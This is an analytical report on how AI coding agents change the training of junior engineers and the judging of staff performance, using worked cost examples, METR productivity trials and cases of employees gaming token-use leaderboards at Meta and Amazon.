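None of these data isolate a wage premium for judgement. Payroll records contain age, occupation and pay, but they don't measure how good anyone's decisions are. Higher pay in job advertisements that ask for AI skills wouldn't be evidence of a premium for judgement either, since "AI skills" can mean anything from writing prompts to training models, and the firms that use the phrase may pay more for every job. A researcher would need to measure people's judgement before their pay was set, for example by testing how well they find planted flaws, and then track their pay over several years.

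An employer can estimate the value of better checking. In the earlier example of payment code, a reviewer who finds 40% of the remaining serious faults saves £80 per change on average, so one who finds 60% saves £120. If each reads eight such changes a week for 45 weeks, the better reviewer saves the firm an extra £14,400 a year, which is the most it should add to their pay for that skill. On code where a miss costs a tenth as much, the same skill is worth £1,440. This calculation covers only verification. Somebody who stops the team building a feature that no practice wants may save far more, but the firm can't calculate that saving by counting faults.

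### How people acquire the judgement that firms want

Senior engineers mostly learned by fixing small bugs and writing routine code, tasks that employers now give to agents. Hochstein calls the decline in junior hiring unsurprising and depressing, because an industry that stops hiring juniors eventually has no seniors.

People who already have the skill may also lose it. In a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic in August 2025, some worried about losing deeper technical competence or becoming less able to supervise the AI. The best-established evidence that Margondai and colleagues review comes from aviation, where pilots who relied on automation largely kept their manual skills but got worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. This is worrying for employers, who now want engineers to diagnose and decide as they supervise agents.

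Other evidence is more reassuring. The first section described a fall in cancer-screening performance among doctors who had worked with AI, but neither the number of growths they found per procedure nor their detection of advanced growths fell significantly. That is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill. In two reviews covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, pupils who used calculators got better at arithmetic and problem-solving. Margondai and colleagues hypothesise that generative AI might differ because it takes over composing an argument as well as storing facts or doing sums.

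For software, the only evidence found was industry data and people's own reports. The evidence about pilots and doctors concerns people who lost some of a skill they once had. A junior who has used agents from the first day may never acquire such a skill, or may acquire it faster by seeing hundreds of solutions a month. The calculator studies are closest to that case because they followed learners, and their results are somewhat encouraging. But pupils normally have a teacher who knows the right answer and marks their work, which many junior engineers cannot count on.

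### When training a junior pays

Suppose the dental software firm trains a junior for two years. These figures are invented.

| Over two years | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Junior's pay and overheads | £90,000 | £90,000 |
| Senior colleagues' time | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Value of the junior's work | £80,000 | £50,000 |
| Net cost of training (C) | £30,000 | £60,000 |

The value falls because agents now do the routine work that used to pay for part of the training. After two years, the person understands the code and how dental practices run, and is worth B = £15,000 a year more to the firm than an equally experienced outsider on the same pay. Let q be the chance that they leave at the end of any year, starting with the second year of training. The firm can then expect them to stay for (1 − q)/q more years, and training pays when

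B × (1 − q)/q > C, which is the same as q < B/(B + C).

When the leaving rate, q, is 25%, the expected stay is three years and the benefit of training is £45,000. Training used to make the firm £15,000 and now loses it £15,000. The highest leaving rate at which training breaks even has dropped from 33% to 20%. A firm in this position could stop hiring juniors even if nobody there thinks juniors have become worse.

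The value of the junior's work is the least certain assumption. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, AI did not clearly help senior engineers more than others. If an agent helps a junior produce £90,000 worth of useful work, training costs less than before. Whether the agent helps that much depends on how much time senior staff spend checking the work.

B could also rise. If many firms stop training, experienced outsiders will become scarce and expensive, so a trained person who stays out of loyalty or interest will save the firm more. At B = £30,000 the benefit is £90,000 and training pays again, even with agents. But rival firms can offer the trained person more money, and they can do this more easily when the skill is general. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in the 1960s that firms have little reason to pay for skills that are just as useful elsewhere. A firm therefore gains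 most from teaching skills specific to its customers and its code.

Better AI can reduce the expected benefit of training, just as resignations do. Suppose there is a 15% chance each year that a new model makes the trained person's extra knowledge worthless. The chance that the benefit lasts another year falls from 75% to about 64%, and the expected benefit falls from £45,000 to about £26,000, which is less than even the old cost of £30,000. Firms that expect agents to review their own code well by 2029 have a reason to avoid training reviewers now, but if they are wrong, the shortage of reviewers will take years to fix.

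When a trained engineer moves to a competitor, the first firm loses the £60,000 it spent on training, but the industry keeps the engineer. Each firm may therefore do best to let others do the training, which leaves all of them short of engineers. Large employers with low staff turnover are best placed to train people anyway. Smaller ones could share the cost through an apprenticeship scheme, or ask trainees to repay part of it if they leave early, though this would put off applicants without savings.

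### Redesigning the junior job

Published accounts of AI in companies describe reorganisation more often than new ways to train beginners. People interviewed for *Working with AI* said the most valuable uses often involved rearranging roles and workplaces around AI. At Anthropic, a team that wrote short texts for the company's website, such as greetings, built a system for Claude to write them, then moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Employees there with at least a year's service were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025.

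These changes help people who already have a job. Anthropic has also given staff shares and set up an early warning system for jobs at risk, but according to its own study, "none directly address the slowdown in junior hires". The larger intern programmes at Shopify and Cloudflare are closer to a remedy because they bring in many beginners, but it will take years to see whether those interns become good reviewers.

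A smaller firm can change what a junior does all day without waiting for their results. In the dental team, the junior reads six changes a week before the senior engineer does and notes whether to accept each one and why. The senior then reviews them as usual, and the two compare notes for ten minutes on each change. The senior was going to read the code anyway, so the training takes one extra hour a week. The junior learns what they missed, and this feedback raised the rate of catching errors in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

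The junior should also spend some time working without an agent, perhaps one morning a week on a real bug, and explain the bug's cause before fixing it. A day each month listening to the receptionist at a dental practice would teach the junior something that isn't in any repository. No direct evidence shows that either exercise improves judgement, but both cost the employer little, and the pilots' experience gives some reason to practise diagnosis by hand.

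The seniors' time then limits how many juniors the team can take. Suppose each senior has 15 hours a week for review and supervision, the risky changes need nine hours a week in total, and each new junior needs five. One senior has six hours left and can take one junior. Two seniors have 21 hours left and can take four, if the number of risky changes stays the same. A team with one overloaded senior that wants to train people should therefore hire a second senior first.

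The firm can test the arrangement by giving each junior a new set of planted flaws every six months and comparing the share they catch with the seniors' share. If a junior who began at 20% matches the seniors in eighteen months, the training period in the calculation drops by a quarter and the firm can afford for more juniors to leave. If the junior's share hasn't changed after a year, the firm is paying them to watch agents work without getting better at catching flaws.

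## Judging performance when output is easy to produce

A test with planted flaws can show whether a junior is learning to review. Managers also have to rate everyone's ordinary work, usually once or twice a year, and the ratings decide bonuses and promotions. Many have relied on counts of what people produced, which are now easy to raise with agents.

### What the counts used to show

Counting an engineer's merged changes or a consultant's finished reports was always a crude measure, but each one took effort, so a high count at least showed that someone had worked hard and could do the job. In a newspaper commentary, *When AI makes your best employee look average on paper*, Zackrison (2026) points out that this made sense while one person did the whole task. Employees who work through agents mostly guide them and check the results. Those who check most carefully finish less, so the person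 with the worse numbers may be the one the firm most needs to keep.

The effort of producing output also used to stop bad ideas. Cate Huston, who ran the experiment with automated review checks, argues in *Judgement > Output* (2026) that people could turn an idea down as too much work and never had to explain why it was bad. Someone pushing a pet project eventually ran out of time. With an agent, the same person can send colleagues ten pages that they have to read, and so does harm instead of just getting nothing done.

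Finer measures don't solve this, because features, bugs and the "story points" teams use to estimate effort have no standard size, as Shore (2026) points out in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*. Shore defines productivity as value produced divided by money spent, so a team can deliver faster without becoming more productive.

Lines of code are the worst case. In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, changes that developers made with AI were on average somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long as those they made without it. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses this to interpret Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. If coding took a share β of a researcher's time, code output rises M-fold and nothing else gets faster, a standard economic model puts the rise in useful output at

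U = M^β.

With M at 8 and β at one half, U is 2.8. If the AI's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be (the middle of METR's range), M drops to 4.4 and U to 2.1. Kwa's estimate is about 2.5, though some METR colleagues disagree. Kwa also describes "barely useful code", which people would never have written by hand, such as a program that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other.

AI is unlikely to inflate everyone's output count by the same factor, because some people let the agent write at length or build things nobody needs, while others cut its work down before they submit it. Managers who rank people by that count will therefore probably get the order wrong.

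### Ranking staff by the tokens they use

Some large technology companies began to measure how much AI their employees used. The usual unit is the token, a piece of text of about four characters that a model reads or writes. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes Claudeonomics, a leaderboard that an employee built to rank Meta's 85,000 workers by tokens used. It listed the top 250 by name, some with titles such as "Token Legend". In thirty days staff used more than 60 trillion tokens, an average of about 700 million each. The top user used 281 billion, 400 times the average, which could have cost Meta $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. Some employees ran agents for hours to raise their totals. The leaderboard's creator took it down two days after the press reported on it.

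Staff at Amazon ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar ranking, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026). Amazon had told them that their token use would not count in performance reviews, but several worried that managers watched it anyway. The company later closed the leaderboard, saying it had succeeded in encouraging people to use AI. Employees instead told 404 Media that it closed because cheating was easy and the waste was expensive. One said they had cheated after managers told them they weren't using AI enough.

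Roytburg cites Goodhart's law, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The case for rewarding AI use is that people seldom change how they work without a push, as the analyst Gil Luria, who criticised Amazon's ranking, acknowledged. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, has said that his best engineer spends the equivalent of a salary on tokens and is five to ten times more productive as a result. Even if that is right, good engineers may use many tokens because they have a lot of worthwhile work to give to agents, and someone without such work can use just as many.

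By November 2026 Amazon's engineering leaders were calling token use and adoption rates deeply flawed metrics. In a memo quoted in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* (Neely, 2026), they told engineers that if AI tools don't help their work, "that is a finding, not a failing", and asked them to document why. In the same memo they recommended watching the tenth of staff who use AI least. An engineer who documents that the tools don't help may well be in that tenth, and Neely doubts that anyone reading the data could tell this engineer from one who refuses to try.

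### What companies now put in their reviews

Meta went furthest among the big companies. In November 2025 its head of people, Janelle Gale, told staff that "AI-driven impact" would become a core expectation in 2026, according to The Daily Star's *Meta to measure employee performance by 'AI impact'* (2025). The change did not affect the 2025 reviews, but employees could already list AI achievements in their self-assessments. By February 2026 the policy was fully in force (Abdullahi, 2026, *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews*). Meta also introduced Checkpoint, a review system that sorts employees into four groups and rewards output over effort, according to Fortune.

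It is better to ask employees about their impact than about how many tokens they use. But if a company rewards output, its managers have to distinguish valuable output from the rest, and they can't rely on a self-assessment full of AI achievements to do that.

Shopify's reviews also asked how staff used AI. *Shopify CEO* (Southern, 2026) reports that the chief executive has since said the answers "didn't matter" and that the question can give a company a reputation to live up to. On that account, the question was meant to change behaviour, and employees who took it for a measurement had no way of knowing that.

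The security company Mimecast separates use from value more explicitly. Its managers consider AI in reviews, but employees get no credit for how much they use it or how much time it saves them, according to Stoller (2026), in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*. Bonuses depend partly on company-wide targets. Yet AI agents send managers regular reports on each employee's AI use and token efficiency, and people who don't adopt an "AI-native mindset" would tend to be rated below expectations. Given what happened at Amazon, some Mimecast employees probably try to look good in those reports.

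Employees can't meet a company-wide target by padding their own numbers, but such a target does little to reward one person's judgement. If an engineer's good decision earns a firm of 1,000 people an extra £100,000, and the firm shares it equally, the engineer gets £100. To reward the engineer individually, a manager has to know who made the decision.

### What managers find hard to see

In a survey commissioned by the software company monday.com, 63% of 200 directors and senior managers in Singapore said it had become harder to gauge an employee's original contribution, the highest share among the seven countries surveyed (AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals*, 2026). An employee may research a report, then use one AI tool to draft it and another to polish it, and the manager cannot see who framed the problem or caught the serious mistake.

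In the same survey, 87% of respondents had already changed how they evaluate staff. Of those, 79% gave more weight to how well people prompt AI, 75% rewarded how often they use it and 63% gave more weight to critical thinking. About 65% of all respondents therefore rewarded frequent use, even after the leaderboards had publicly failed. Monday.com, which sells software for tracking work, has an interest in finding that managers have lost track of it. The result fits the other evidence, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

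Zackrison describes two mistakes managers make when judging someone who works with an agent. Managers tend to assume the person is wrong when the person and the agent disagree. They also mistake the agent's quality for the person's, so someone can look brilliant because their agent is well tuned, or careless because it is poor. A manager can check for the second mistake by asking whether the employee improved the agent or inherited it.

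### Why asking the employee is not enough

Managers can ask people how much more they get done with AI, and METR's trials are the best evidence on how far to trust the answers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers listed 246 real tasks in large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task, to keep easy tasks from ending up mostly in one group.

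The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it and believed afterwards that it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts, whom METR paid for accurate forecasts, were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

Those tools are long out of date and the developers knew their code unusually well, so the 19% figure is no guide to 2026. People's own estimates were off by about 40 percentage points. That error is more relevant to a performance review, and newer models won't necessarily correct it.

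METR began a second trial in August 2025, with better tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both margins of error extend to 9% more time. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), Becker and colleagues say these figures probably understate the gain. Keen AI users declined to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld some tasks they didn't want to do by hand.

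A reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates that AI made developers 6% faster overall and 12% faster on tasks where they had predicted it would save substantial time. Developers may therefore know which tasks AI helps with, even though they are poor at estimating how much it helps.

In early 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the rise in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR's own employees, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people gave answers of tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated it. (The sample came largely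 from GitHub, universities and METR's own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so the medians don't describe programmers in general.)

METR's newest design uses neither self-reports nor a condition without AI. In a pilot in November 2026, METR randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. Those with the newer Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). The gain is easy to measure because everyone has the same task and the result can be timed, whereas colleagues in an ordinary team usually do different tasks.

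A manager can still learn from a self-assessment by asking people about things they can know. "Which of the agent's suggestions did you reject this quarter, and why?" is a better question than "How much faster are you?"

### When a machine does the judging

Managers are also short of time, and some use a model to judge work. In a survey of 1,000 managers by Headway, 33% had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review, down from 41% in a similar survey a year earlier (TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review*). Cost is another incentive. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid $11.67 for ChatGPT to grade 4,160 picture captions and $6,480 for three graduate students to grade the same captions.

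An experiment in November 2024 tested whether people work differently when a machine judges them. The 208 online workers who took part each wrote captions for twenty photographs and were asked to make them as interesting, effortful and accurate as possible. A caption in the top 30% for its picture earned a $1 bonus. Half the workers were told that ChatGPT would choose the winners and half that a graduate student would, and neither group knew about the other.

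| Average per caption | Judge: ChatGPT | Judge: graduate student |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 251 characters | 229 characters |
| Time spent | 85 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Score from ChatGPT (out of 9) | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Score from graduate students (out of 9) | 5.07 | 4.97 |

People who expected a machine to judge their captions wrote 27.8% of a standard deviation more and spent less time writing. Their captions scored 12.1% to 20.5% of a standard deviation lower than others of the same length, depending on who graded them and how.

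In the last row of the table, the students slightly preferred the captions that people had written for ChatGPT, which seems to contradict this. But the students gave about one extra point per 100 characters, and these captions were 22 characters longer. Length alone would predict a score about 0.22 points higher, and the actual difference was only 0.10. The students therefore rated the captions a little better overall, but worse than expected for their length. That is a loss if readers didn't want the extra words, which is usually the case in an office, where somebody has to read them.

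The effect is modest, and it comes from strangers in a 75-minute session with an older model. Participants also said they would be happier with a high score from a person (4.41 out of five) than from ChatGPT (4.09), which may partly explain why they took more care. If that is the reason and it also holds in offices, a manager who uses a model to summarise the year's work should still read some of it and tell people which pieces.

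### Two engineers and their colleagues' time

Suppose two engineers on the dental team, Ana and Ben, have the same job and the same agents. At the end of the quarter, their manager adds up how much work each engineer's changes created for everybody else.

| One quarter | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 40 | 24 |
| Colleagues' time per change | 1.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Colleagues' time on all changes | 60 hours | 12 hours |
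| Share that colleagues had to rework | 20% | 5% |
| Rework, at 5 hours each | 40 hours | 6 hours |
| Total cost to others | 100 hours | 18 hours |

Ana's count was two-thirds higher than Ben's, but colleagues spent two and a half working weeks on her changes and about two days on his. A firm that rewarded the count would promote Ana and tell Ben to speed up. The firm with the mandate to double pull requests came close to rewarding the count.

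Ana may still contribute more than Ben. Her 16 extra changes took 82 extra hours of colleagues' time, or about five hours each, so she contributes more if a typical change is worth ten hours of a colleague's time. But if review limits the team's output, reviewers' hours are worth more. At the 2.4-fold rate from the earlier production-function example, each of her extra changes would have to be worth about twelve ordinary hours for her to contribute more.

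That assumes Ana's changes are as valuable as Ben's. If 16 of the 40 were of no use to the practices, the two engineers delivered the same amount of useful work, and Ana's required more than five times as much work from the others.

The manager should also find out what kind of work each of them had. Payment code takes longer to review than screen layouts, so an engineer who takes the risky jobs will seem to need more review time. Luck is unlikely to explain Ben's low rework rate, because if his true rate were also 20%, he would have at most one reworked change out of 24 in only about 3% of quarters. A smaller gap, such as 20% versus 12%, would take more than two years of changes to confirm at this pace.

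### Collecting evidence during the year

The table covers only the burden Ana and Ben placed on other people. To assess their judgement, a manager needs evidence from when they made their decisions, because by December people tend to remember their decisions as right even when they weren't.

The first step is to record decisions as people make them. Chris Jordan of monday.com advises managers to assess people at the points where someone framed the problem, challenged the output or made the final call. The company sells software for this, but a shared document will do. A useful entry takes three minutes:

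> *2 March, Ben. Send the reminder a week ahead for appointments booked more than three months ago, because patients told reception they needed time to rearrange work. Rejected: two texts for everyone (more opt-outs). 70% confident that missed appointments at the trial practices fall by a fifth by June.*

When people attach a probability to each prediction, their manager can later check whether their confidence was justified. One common measure, the Brier score, averages (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Suppose Ana and Ben each make ten predictions and six come true. If Ana said 90% every time, her score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81, or 0.33, which is worse than if she had always said 50%. If Ben said 60% every time, his is 0.24. Ten predictions are far too few to rank people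 by, and anyone can improve their score by predicting only safe things, so the score is more useful for discussion than as a target.

Next, the manager samples finished work at random and asks its author to explain it. Six changes a quarter at fifteen minutes each take an hour and a half per person. If an engineer can't explain 30% of their changes, a sample of six has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If they can't explain 10%, the chance is 47%, so sampling over two or three quarters is better than relying on one. The author can use a model to prepare an explanation, as long as they then understand the change. As in the interview exercise, the manager then alters a fact ("what if the practice closes on Fridays?"). The same method works for a consultant's report.

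The third piece of evidence is how much work a person creates for colleagues, as in the table. People are bad at estimating their own time, so reviewers can log the time they spend on reviews for two weeks each quarter. The team's records already show the number of review rounds and later fixes. The log should also include the help each person gives colleagues. Zackrison lists contributions that never show in output, such as describing an agent's fault precisely enough for someone to fix it and handling the angry call that the agent can't.

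Then the manager goes back to older work. A December review can cover what people released up to June, which has had six months to show results. The manager can check whether the practices used the feature, whether the team had to roll it back, and whether somebody else could change the code without calling its author. For a consultant, the manager can check whether the client acted on the advice and what happened. Huston complains that the industry never learned to value the work that prevents incidents. Six months without incidents is about the only evidence such work leaves.

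Last, managers should credit people who rightly stop work. Suppose a practice asks for reminders in twelve languages and Ben finds that its patients have only ever asked for three. He writes that down, and the team builds three. If each language takes colleagues four hours to check and put live, he has saved them 36 hours, which a count of merged changes will not show. The credit should apply only to requests that came from somebody else, so that people don't invent bad ideas in order to reject them. The manager should also check months later whether the practice asked again. Amazon's "finding, not a failing" applies the same principle to AI tools, and it will work only if the first people to report such findings get good reviews.

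### Objections to judging judgement

Huston makes the most serious objection, that judgement is hard to define and in practice often means "agrees with me". Written reasons help because a manager can rate the reasoning behind a decision before learning the outcome, and can look for cases where the employee disagreed and was right. A second assessor helps too. If two managers' ratings correlate at 0.4, the reliability of their average is 0.57 by the formula for panels of judges, compared with 0.4 for one manager. That is still poor for deciding someone's pay, so small differences in rating should not lead to large differences in bonus.

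Bias also gets into the conversations, because a fluent speaker can make a weak decision sound good. Managers can let people answer in writing, ask everyone the same questions and remove names from sampled work before a second person rates it. In a team of six, people will recognise each other's work even without names, but the firm can still compare ratings across teams by sex, age and working pattern, and ask for the evidence behind the ratings where a gap appears.

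Slow feedback is a drawback because someone who joined in September has no six-month results by December, and someone who makes a run of bad decisions may move on before anybody notices. Employers have to judge newcomers by early signs such as explanations and rework. For everyone else the lag is tolerable, because salaries are also slow to change.

Reviewing employees' work can also become surveillance. Almog and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Dickinson and Villeval, who found that monitoring reduces people's effort once it passes a certain threshold, and a 2002 field experiment in call centres by Nagin and colleagues, in which workers adjusted strategically to how closely the firm checked them. Sampling a few changes and having employees write a decision log is less intrusive than a daily report on tokens, but it can still become oppressive if the manager treats every entry as evidence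 against the employee. It helps to let employees see and correct everything in their own file. Amazon's staff did not believe that token counts were harmless while managers could see them, so a firm that doesn't want individual AI use to affect ratings should give managers only team totals.

All this adds to managers' work, and in the monday.com survey, 44% of the Singapore managers said that AI had lengthened their working hours. A manager with eight people would spend twelve hours a quarter on the sampled explanations, and reading the logs and looking up old releases might double that. A firm that can't spare the time could sample half as much and accept rougher ratings. It would probably still learn more than it does from counting merged changes, although nobody has tested this.
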